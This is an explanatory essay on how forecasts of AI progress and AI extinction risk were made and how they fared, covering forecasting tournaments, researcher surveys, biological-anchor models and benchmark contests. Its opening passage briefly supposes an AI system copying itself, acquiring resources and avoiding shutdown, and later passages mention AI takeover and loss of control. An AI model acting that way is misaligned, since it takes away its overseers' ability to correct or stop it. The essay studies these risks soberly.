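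One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar body would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said that such a finding would raise their estimate from about 0.1% to about 1%, but they gave it around a 1% chance, so they didn't expect to change their estimate. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, a reduction of about 5%.

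The two sides agreed more about the distant future. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant areas by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to AI causing at least one of several very bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the human population and very low well-being, so some of this agreement comes from asking about a broader set of outcomes. But timing clearly matters too, since the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

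The institute attributes part of the remaining disagreement to how the groups reason about unprecedented events. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. These are two reference classes for the same event, and nobody has shown which is right. The sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% may reflect that choice more than anything either group knew about AI.

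### What researchers say in surveys

AI Impacts has collected the largest samples by surveying people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, it asked them to suppose that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5% each time.

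The individual experts behind this seemingly stable median disagreed a good deal. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), 48% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance, and 25% gave it zero. The format may have encouraged some of those zeros, because someone who thinks the chance is one in a million has to enter 0.0001% and adjust the other four figures so that they all add up to 100%.

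In 2023 the survey also gave respondents one of three direct questions about extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

| What the 2023 survey asked about | Number answering | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming machines surpass humans at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
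| The same, through human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same as the second row, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall, yet it got the higher median. AI Impacts saw the same thing in 2022 and suggested that it might be noise, since a different group of only about 150 people answered each question. Noise is a poor explanation for the 2023 result, because the samples were larger and the two means differ by about 2.7 standard errors. AI Impacts also offered a more convincing explanation, that people find a specific story easier to imagine than a general category and so judge it more probable.

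The five-outcome question assumes that the powerful machines exist, so if anything it should have drawn the higher answers, but its mean was only 9%. Adding a 100-year limit to the extinction question left the median at 5%. Perhaps many respondents used "5%" to mean "unlikely, but worth worrying about", and would have given the same answer to several different questions.

The median also doesn't show how many answers were high. On the question about extinction from AI advances, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points. Since nobody can answer below zero, at least a quarter of respondents must have given 19% or more.

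Wording had an even larger effect on dates in the same survey. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they gave the same chance for every *occupation* by 2116. The questions had different preambles, and Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap. They take such effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts, including the averages.

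### Who answered, and who didn't

The response rate was 17% in 2022 and, despite a $50 reward, 15% in 2023. In the 2023 survey, 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 6%, if no nonrespondents would have done so, to about 91%, if all of them would have.

Grace and colleagues kept the 2023 survey invitations vague about the subject so that people with strong views about AI risk wouldn't be more likely to open them, and they found no sign of response bias large enough to change the results much. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) compared respondents with non-respondents in a similar 2019 survey, which had a 20% response rate. Respondents had published less influential work and were more likely to work at universities. In the 2023 survey, researchers in universities and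 in industry both gave a median of 5% for extinction, so an excess of academics probably didn't distort that figure. These checks can't rule out that respondents and non-respondents differed in how worried they were, because nobody can observe that in people who don't reply.

Self-selected groups can give much higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a public event at Harvard University a slightly altered version of the extinction question. Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40–60% band, about ten times the researchers' 5%. The audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, they picked from bands instead of writing a number, and they were surveyed after more than two further years of rapid progress in AI. We can't tell how much each of these differences contributed to the gap.

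### Percentages and odds

The largest recorded effect of question format comes from a survey of college graduates that accompanied the XPT. One version asked for the risk as a percentage. Another asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", and gave examples of the odds of very unlikely events. Grace and colleagues report that the two versions' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million. A cut of that size would turn 2% into 1 in 50 million.

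The survey changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't show which change affected the estimates. Someone who thinks in percentages may hardly consider anything below 1%, while someone who has just read about the odds of a lightning strike may be drawn towards tiny numbers. One commenter on the XPT announcement proposed separating the two effects by giving some people rare events as percentages and others everyday events as odds.

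An employee of the institute thought experts would be harder to sway, because most of the XPT's experts had settled views and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. Grace and colleagues also expect a smaller effect among AI researchers. They note that researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little, and infer that more examples of risks probably wouldn't drastically lower their answers. That inference is weak. As the paper acknowledges, people may think about AI risk because it already worries them. The effect could also be much smaller among experts and still be enormous. If expertise cut it from a factor of a million to a factor of a thousand, the AI experts' 3% would become about one in 33,000.

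### How much one number can tell

When two estimates of the same risk differ, the ratio between them sets a minimum for how wrong at least one must be. If one group says 20% and another says 0.12%, the ratio is about 167. At least one group must be wrong by a factor of about 13 or more, whatever the correct figure is, because 13 times 13 is roughly 167. The same reasoning gives a minimum factor of 2.8 for the XPT medians for 2100 and nearly a thousand for the two versions of the college graduates' survey. Both estimates in each pair could be off by much more than these minimums.

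Someone who answers "3%" considers the risk neither negligible nor likely, at least when answering in percentages, but there is little reason to treat that answer as different from another person's 1% or 8% on a differently worded question.

Comparisons made by the same people in the same format may be more reliable. In the surveys before and after the XPT, the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among risks to humanity. The superforecasters and the experts both gave AI the largest share, although their estimates of the probability of extinction from AI differed by a factor of eight.

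## How did AI predictions made before 2022 turn out?

People have been predicting dates for AI progress since 1950, and enough of those dates have passed to check the predictions. The best-known early predictions had human-level AI arriving too soon, but the most striking errors of 2021 and 2022 came from people who expected too little progress.

### Dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of 257 predictions that two researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected from the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 included a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Some predictors gave a range, some gave a year by which they saw a 50% chance of such AI, and some used a phrase like "within thirty years", so Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, for instance, and if someone had predicted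 a slightly weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used their date without adjusting it.

Predicted dates for human-level AI varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. But about a third of the predictions put it 16 to 25 years ahead, including 21 of the 62 that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert and 13 of the other 33. One popular explanation is that such a date is near enough to make the predictor's work sound relevant but too far off to embarrass them during their career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a joke theory that people predict AI for just before their own deaths. The theory fit poorly, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

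The best-known conclusion of Armstrong and Sotala's paper, that experts and amateurs predict alike, came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each prediction was reached, where "expert authority" meant roughly that the prediction appealed to expert intuition without giving further reasons, so Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by who had made them.

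| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but people who had chosen to work on AGI expected it much sooner than other AI researchers did. They may have chosen that work because they expected AGI sooner. The table doesn't show which group was more accurate.

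Armstrong and Sotala also looked at 15 predictions whose dates had already passed, found the same clustering, and concluded that newer predictions probably had the same errors. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because any list of failed dates for something that hasn't happened yet will make the people who gave them look too optimistic. A prediction could fail by 2012 only if its date was before 2012, so the list leaves out nearly everyone who gave a distant date. It also leaves out everyone who was too pessimistic, because nobody can show that a date is too late until human-level AI arrives.

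There is some better evidence of early optimism. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports that all six predictions from before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away, while the median for the whole dataset was 30 years. If early and late predictors had been equally optimistic, the chance of this would be under 2%. But a 1970s survey of about ten times as many people found that most computer scientists didn't expect human-level AI until after 2014. The more optimistic people seem to have been the ones who published predictions. AI Impacts (2015) compared later surveys with public statements and estimated that the statements put AI less than a decade earlier than the surveys did.

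The median date in the data from Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper was 2030. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* used the earliest year by which each person thought AI was more likely than not to have arrived, and its median was 2037. Neither year has come yet, and both look much more reasonable now than a reader of the paper would have expected in 2012.

Armstrong and Sotala also had a reason to distrust the dates that didn't depend on the spreadsheet. Experts tend to judge well when they get quick feedback, and people who forecast human-level AI get almost none. Armstrong and Sotala added that people can estimate how long a lot of hard work will take, but not when someone will have a new idea. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that was open from 1859 until November 2026, when a proof found with AI settled it.

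### The 2016 survey's milestones

Forecasts about narrower tasks can be checked sooner. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first AI Impacts survey, of 352 machine learning researchers. A few dozen of them estimated when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. The table compares some of the median dates with what happened. For milestones reached by 2023, the actual years come from Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, a June 2023 essay that graded the whole list.

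| Task | Median forecast | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2019 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | 2021 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions using the internet | 2026 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high grades | 2026 | 2023 |
| Beat the best players at the video game Angry Birds | 2019 | Not by mid-2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | 2022 | Not by mid-2023 |
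| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | By 2026 |
| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | By 2026, arguably |

The two dates for mathematics were by far the least accurate. In 2026 AI solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which are much harder than any student contest problem. It is debatable whether AI "routinely" comes up with its own theorems, as the last milestone requires, but the researchers' median date for that was still 33 years away.

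Alexander, writing before any of this, called the survey's accuracy "mind-boggling", citing the experts' prediction of 2023 for history essays as exactly right. But that date comes from only half of the survey, and the paper's combined figure is 2026. The survey asked its question in two ways. Some respondents gave the year by which a task had a 50% chance of being feasible, while others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 or 50 years, which usually produced later dates. For a song good enough for the US top 40, the first group's median date for a 50% chance was ten years away, but the second group put the chance within ten years at only 27.5%.

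Alexander was also impressed that only one milestone, Angry Birds, fell outside the experts' 90% range. However, by June 2023 the date for 90% confidence had passed for only three of the 32 milestones, including Angry Birds, so very few forecasts could have failed in this way.

Levermore (2023) scored the survey more formally, using the half of respondents who had given years. Their forecasts implied that about nine of the 32 milestones would be reached by February 2023, and Levermore judged that ten had been. Their Brier score was 0.21. It would have been worse if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long (about 0.27) or to happen 1.5 times sooner (0.29). So the respondents got the overall pace about right.

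The score is weaker evidence that the experts knew which tasks would come first. Someone who expected nine successes, but had no idea which milestones they would be, could have given every milestone a 28% chance and scored 0.216. Levermore's method rounds some forecasts down, which probably made the experts' score 5–10% worse than it should be, but even after correcting for this, they do only slightly better than the flat 28% forecast. They also beat a random reshuffling of their own dates, which scored 0.31, but that is a weak baseline because reshuffling attaches confident forecasts to the wrong milestones.

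The errors also followed a pattern. Levermore notes that AI progressed faster than the researchers expected in text and coding, and slower in games and robotics. These errors roughly cancelled out in the total, so the survey could appear unbiased despite large misses in both directions.

All these counts depend on who grades them. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) defined a feasible task as one that one of the best-resourced labs could do within a year if it chose to, which outsiders can't observe. Levermore judged in February 2023 that AI had not yet met the essay milestone, while Alexander, writing that June, counted it as reached in 2023. Both said AI had not yet outperformed professional testers on all Atari games, but *Atari early* had counted that milestone as reached ahead of schedule.

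In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts asked a new group of researchers about the same milestones as in 2016. The typical predicted date was now three years later. It would have moved by six years if researchers had kept saying "about seven years from now", and not at all if nothing had changed their minds. Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem, and that the 2016 group was lucky to be asked when it was.

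By Alexander's count, nine milestones arrived earlier than the researchers surveyed in 2022 had forecast, and none arrived later. The lack of late arrivals is uninformative, because the earliest median forecast was 2024 and so no milestone could have been late by June 2023. The early arrivals do count against the forecasts. AI had already reached three of the nine milestones when the survey went out, including the poker milestone, which the researchers expected in 2027. About three months later, ChatGPT reached another five, which they had expected to take between four and ten years.

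### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, paid for a forecasting contest on four benchmarks. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two test video recognition and how well image classifiers resist deliberately misleading inputs. About 60 to 70 people on the forecasting platform Hypermind predicted the best score any AI system would reach by the end of June in each of the next four years.

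| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Resistance to misleading images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters' 90% ranges contained two of the four results, missing those for MATH and MMLU. Progress was faster than the central forecast on three of the four benchmarks and slower on the one most closely related to safety.

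The 50% score on MATH came from Google's Minerva model, and Google published it on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been a little too high, and people might have remembered the contest for its optimism. The forecasts for later years would still have been too low. In 2021 the forecasters expected 21% on MATH by June 2023 and 52% by 2025, with a range for 2025 of roughly 40% to 60%. The score in June 2023 was 69.6%, already above the range forecast for 2025. By 2025 the best systems were scoring over 97% on a 500-problem version of the test.

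The platform may have contributed to the error, but forecasters with better pay and a better interface also underestimated progress. Hypermind's prizes worked out at about $20 per person per question, and its interface limited how wide a range people could enter. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast, without that limit, from Samotsvety, the group of successful forecasters whose estimate of AI takeover was much higher than the XPT's. The 50.3% that AI reached in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

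In 2021, Steinhardt had been surprised that the forecasters expected so much progress on MATH. In July 2022, after the first results, he published his own forecasts for the following June. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared them with other forecasts. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result, 86.4%, at the 66th, so he was slightly too high on MATH and slightly too low on MMLU. The Metaculus crowd did a little better. Hypermind's new forecasts captured the MATH score but were again far too low on MMLU.

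This improvement is encouraging, but it comes from two benchmarks over one year, and the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt both had the fresh shock of Minerva to learn from. Steinhardt also checked whether his reasoning had been sound. He had named most of the sources of progress in advance, but had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more data as well. (The XPT asked about the same two benchmarks for 2024, and the next section covers how its participants did.)

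### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a charitable foundation, replaced intuition about dates with a calculation. It starts from the amount of computation needed to train an AI system as capable as a person. Nobody knows this number, so Cotra made several guesses based on biology, such as the computing power of the human brain, and weighted them. The report then estimates how fast the computation available for training will grow. If the growth rate is constant, the wait is

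years = log(required ÷ available) ÷ log(growth per year).

The growth per year is the product of three trends: companies spend more on training, each dollar buys more computation, and better algorithms get more out of each unit of computation. Cotra's weighted average gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by about 2052.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's inputs with what happened, drawing on a 2025 assessment by John Crox that uses data from the research group Epoch. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation, so she more or less foresaw giant data centres. She did not account for companies also running each training job for longer. Her largest error was on algorithms. She assumed their efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, but Epoch's figure is about 200%, which means it triples every year.

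Faster algorithmic progress can bring the forecast date forward by years. Suppose the required computation was a trillion times what was available in 2020, and physical computation grows 3.6-fold a year, which is Epoch's figure. If algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year, effective computation grows about 4.7-fold a year and the gap closes in 18 years. If they improve threefold a year, effective computation grows nearly 11-fold and the gap closes in 12 years. Cotra's model was more complicated, but faster growth shortens the wait in the same way.

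Cotra's 30% was too low for two reasons. First, she relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones like this. Second, she deliberately assumed slower progress than the study had found, because researchers could optimise directly for a narrow benchmark and she doubted that they could do so for human-level AI. In the example above, using the study's 68% would have cut the wait from 18 years to about 15, making a little under half of the total correction. She wrote at the time that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

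*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra with seeing that progress would come from computation. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. If he is right, the most important input was algorithmic progress, which Cotra researched least.

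The 2052 date looks late for two reasons. The stronger one is the mistake about algorithms, which anyone can check against data. The weaker one is that most people in the debate now give earlier dates. Cotra moved to 2040 in 2022, partly because language models had impressed her more than she expected. Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model, which added AI's contribution to its own development, moved its date from 2053 to 2043. But these are also forecasts and could be wrong. The guesses about how much computation human-level AI needs are still untested, and if the true figure is much higher than Cotra thought, that error could offset the one about algorithms.

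### The early Metaculus record

Metaculus has the longest scored record on AI from these years, though it's still short. Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 AI questions from the platform in 2019, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 had resolved unambiguously (Prieto, 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*).

Forecasters on Metaculus did not consistently underestimate AI progress. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, a review from 2021, found that they were overconfident on one group of questions and that the results surprised them in both directions. Open Philanthropy describes the review's overall finding, from 64 questions, as weak evidence that forecasters tended to expect faster progress than occurred. In Steinhardt's contest a year later, forecasters made the opposite error and expected progress to be slower than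 it was. The two sets of questions may have covered different things, but the dates matter too, since the review ended before the large advances in language models of 2022. Anyone who had responded to the review, or to Armstrong and Sotala, by pushing AI dates back a little would soon have been badly wrong about MATH.

Metaculus publishes two combined forecasts. One summarizes the community's predictions, and the other gives more weight to people with better records. The two perform very differently on AI. Their mean Brier scores on yes-or-no questions about AI were as follows.

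| When the forecast was made | AI questions | Community | Weighted by record |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the question resolved | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 |
| Six months earlier | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 |
| A year earlier | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 |

A year ahead, the community's AI forecasts did no better than answering 50% every time. On questions about all subjects, it scored 0.145 a year ahead, so it seems that AI was unusually hard for it to predict or that the outcomes of the AI questions were more uncertain. The weighted forecast did well throughout. Neither figure is strong evidence, because there were only 13 questions and many of them were presumably related.

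Metaculus published its own analysis in 2023 after a critic described its AI forecasts as "near chance". Metaculus found that both combined forecasts clearly beat simple baselines, and it disputed that a Brier score of 0.207 is "near chance". Compared with always guessing 50%, 0.207 is a skill of 0.17, which is better than chance, but not by a lot. On questions where only a fifth of the events happen, 0.207 would be worse than the 0.16 scored by giving every event a 20% chance. Alexander cites another comparison, over 56 AI questions, in which Metaculus beat a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened before, but by less than on other subjects.

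These scores don't cover when AGI will arrive, which is probably the question most visitors care about. Metaculus has asked about a fairly undemanding version of AGI, a system that can pass a college admissions test, play video games and converse competently with judges. Alexander found that the community's forecast started at 2055, fell to 2033 after OpenAI released its GPT-3 language model in 2020, and then climbed back by about 15 years for no obvious reason. It dropped again in April 2022, after Google published results that mostly confirmed a trend researchers already knew about. The forecasts can't have been close to the truth at both ends of that range, and there was little new evidence to explain most of the swing.

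## What did the 2022 tournament show when its questions resolved?

When participants in the XPT made their forecasts, most could have known about Minerva's jump on MATH, but none had seen ChatGPT. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which scored forecasts on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Participants had reason to try hard on these questions. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that the tournament offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030 and that people typically spent dozens of hours on it.

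### Four AI results

Both groups expected less progress in AI than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The figures below, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, are the probabilities each group gave to what happened. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages, and the International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for secondary-school students.

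| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the three benchmarks, the percentage is presumably the chance that the group gave to a score at least as high as the one AI reached. Even a calibrated forecaster's percentages should average only 50% over many questions, because the result is as likely to land in the top tenth of their distribution as in any other tenth.

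Both groups averaged well below 50%, but with only four questions, bad luck could be part of the reason. If the questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would average as low as the superforecasters' 9.7% about once in a thousand tries, and as low as the experts' 24.6% about once in 25. They aren't independent, because advances in language models drove all four results. If the four were effectively one question, the chances would rise to about one in ten and one in four. The real chances are somewhere in between, so bad luck alone is an unlikely explanation for the superforecasters' error but a fairly plausible one for the experts'. The resolved questions also included other indicators of AI progress. If the institute highlighted these four because they were the most surprising, both groups should be judged a little less harshly.

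The Olympiad forecasts show how much the choice of scoring rule matters when everyone is badly wrong. The scores below treat the forecasts as answers to a yes-or-no question about whether AI would reach gold by July 2025.

| | Probability given | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.955 | −3.77 |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | 0.835 | −2.45 |
| Always 50% | 50% | 0.250 | −0.69 |

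Both groups' Brier scores are close to 1, the worst possible, and the experts' advantage looks small. It looks larger on the log score, which depends on ratios, because the experts gave the outcome 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Someone who had to prepare for the event would probably care about that ratio, since a 2% chance is easier to ignore than a 9% one.

The date of the gold medal also depended partly on luck. In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything any system had solved. If one more problem had been hard, both companies could have missed gold that year. But the superforecasters' median date for a gold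 medal was 2035, and one unlucky set of problems would not have made that forecast look accurate.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that machine learning researchers had already done better than superforecasters in the second year of Steinhardt's contest. But that year's contest used two of the same benchmarks as the 2022 tournament, so its result is hardly separate evidence.

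The arguments participants wrote in 2022 suggest part of what went wrong. Those who expected little growth in spending on the largest AI training runs argued that costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years and that current increases couldn't continue for many more. Cotra's assumption in 2020 that spending would keep growing was close to what happened. Doubting that fast growth will last is often sensible, but here it led participants to underestimate growth that continued for years.

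### Hydrogen and carbon capture

The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

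The experts were closer than the superforecasters on all four AI questions, but the superforecasters were closer on both climate questions. In each case the experts had expected the technology to advance faster than the superforecasters had. If experts tend to expect fast technological change in general, they would produce this pattern even without special insight into AI. People may also specialise in a technology because they expect it to succeed, in which case experts would look accurate in whichever fields happened to do well. Two climate questions are too few to establish either explanation, but they make it harder to read the AI results as evidence of the experts' knowledge.

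Another possible reason for the opposite errors is that someone has to finance and build a carbon capture plant before it captures anything, whereas a developer can raise a benchmark score by releasing a new model. Levermore found a similar split between software and robotics in the 2016 survey. If this explanation is right, a lesson from MATH may not apply to physical tasks.

### Superforecasters, experts and the public

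Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts answering questions in their own fields. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that only 0.18 standard deviations separated the most accurate group from the least accurate, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. The differences between groups were not statistically significant.

A tournament of this size would usually miss a difference that small. With 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, the standard error of the difference between their average scores, measured in standard deviations of individual scores, is

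√(1/89 + 1/80) ≈ 0.15.

A difference has to be about twice as large, 0.30, to count as significant. If the true gap were 0.18, a test would detect it only about one time in five. Restricting the experts to questions in their own fields leaves fewer of them per question, which lowers that chance further. So a large gap is unlikely, but either group could still have a modest advantage.

This calculation accounts only for chance in who took part, but the result also depends on which questions were asked. A tournament with more questions about AI benchmarks and fewer about climate technology would probably have favoured the experts. "Near parity" therefore describes the results for this mix of subjects, and the four AI results, though few, are better evidence about whom to trust on AI.

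The gap between participants and the public was ten times the spread among the participant groups. The institute's sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. Effort probably explains some of this gap, since participants spent dozens of hours on their forecasts and survey respondents presumably spent far less. Careful thought about the questions seems to have mattered far more than whether a participant was a superforecaster or an expert.

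### Losing to "no change"

Individual participants were more accurate than the public, but they did not beat forecasts that assumed no change or extrapolated past trends. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

On unlikely events, a forecast of "no change" can score better than a forecaster who knows the exact probabilities. Suppose ten unrelated events each have a 2% chance of happening. The forecaster gives each event 2%, while "no change" means giving each 0%. There is an 82% chance that none of them happens, in which case "no change" gets a perfect Brier score of 0 and the forecaster gets 0.0004. The forecaster does better only if an event happens. If one does, their Brier score is slightly better, at 0.096 against 0.100, and their log score is infinitely better.

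The institute's main comparison combines all subjects, but AI's past scores allow a rough check of "no change" on the AI questions. The best scores on MATH and MMLU each rose by about 19 points between June 2022 and June 2023, so a forecast of no change for 2024 would have been too low by at least that much on both. A forecast of moderate progress would have been closer. On the Olympiad question, "no change" means a 0% chance of gold. Because AI did win gold, that forecast gets a Brier score of 1 and an infinite log penalty, which is worse than even the superforecasters' 2.3% scores. "No change" was therefore easy to beat on these questions, and the participants probably failed to beat it overall because of their forecasts on other subjects.

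Trend extrapolation is harder to assess for AI because someone has to choose which trend to extend. On MATH, extending only the results before Minerva would have given very low scores for 2024. Treating Minerva's rise from 7% to 50.3% as one year's growth would have put scores above 100% during 2023. A participant in July 2022 could have defended either choice, and the actual scores fell between the two. The Olympiad had no comparable series of scores to extend.

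More recent trend forecasts for AI have also been too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked the figures he had given in March 2025 for what a "continuation of trend" would mean by the end of 2026, and found that they underestimated progress. This is one writer's version of the trend, but it suggests that extrapolation can give forecasts that are too low when progress speeds up. A forecaster who correctly expected the acceleration could beat that baseline. Individual participants didn't show that kind of skill across the XPT's 38 questions.

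### What the median fixed

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual performance, equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to the 84th. The institute found weak evidence that these medians were more accurate than predicting no change, but no evidence that they were more accurate than extrapolating past trends.

Taking the median of several forecasts helps when some are too high and others too low. Suppose five people forecast scores of 40%, 50%, 55%, 60% and 75% on a benchmark. If the result is 57%, their forecasts are off by an average of 9.4 points, while the median is off by only 2. If the result is 85%, all five forecasts are too low, and the median doesn't help: it is off by 30 points, compared with an average of 29 for the individual forecasts.

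The AI questions look more like the second case, since both groups gave low probabilities to all four results. A group's median is still preferable to the forecast of an arbitrary member. But adding participants who share the same view of how fast AI will improve makes the median more stable, not more accurate, and the narrower spread could easily make a wrong forecast look more trustworthy.

### Accuracy and views on extinction

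One purpose of the tournament was to find out whether the people who forecast the near future best also held distinctive views about the long run. If the most accurate participants had mostly given low estimates of extinction risk, or mostly high ones, that would have been a reason to move towards their view. The institute sorted participants into four equal groups by accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' median risk estimates for 2100. It also correlated accuracy with estimates of various long-term risks. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

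Superforecasters didn't have a better record than the AI experts on these 38 questions, which weakens a common reason for preferring their 0.38% estimate of the chance of extinction from AI to the experts' 3%. The results don't support the 3% either, because participants who were worried about the long run weren't noticeably more accurate than the rest.

A near-zero correlation rules out less when there are fewer people. The table shows how large a correlation has to be to count as significant on a standard test, and how large the true correlation has to be for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. These figures assume that everyone answered every question, so the real tournament had somewhat less power to detect a correlation.

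| Participants included | Number | Smallest significant correlation | Detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 169 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| All experts | 80 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| AI experts only | 32 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

These figures make the test look more sensitive than it is, because a score on 38 questions is only a rough measure of a person's skill. Luck in the scores weakens any correlation according to the formula

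observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability,

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. Nobody can read this share off a single round of results. If it were a quarter, the square root would be a half, and a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would appear as 0.15. Even with all 169 people, a test would miss that about half the time. The risk estimates contain noise of their own, which would weaken the correlation further.

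Even a correlation of 0.2 between accuracy and risk estimates could matter, because the estimates are so spread out. Suppose one standard deviation in people's estimates is a factor of ten, which is roughly how widely the AI experts' answers varied. The average estimates of the most and least accurate quarters of participants would then differ by a factor of about three. That difference would be useful to a reader choosing between 0.38% and 3%, but the tournament could easily have missed a correlation this weak.

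A second weakness is that the accuracy scores combine all the subjects. Someone who expected fast technological change would have gained on the AI questions and lost on hydrogen and carbon capture. If such people also tend to worry more about AI, their gains and losses would partly cancel, and overall accuracy would show little connection with concern about AI risk, even if accuracy on the AI questions did. Scoring the AI questions separately avoids this problem, but there are very few of them and they are closely related, so each person's score would depend mostly on one guess about the pace of progress.

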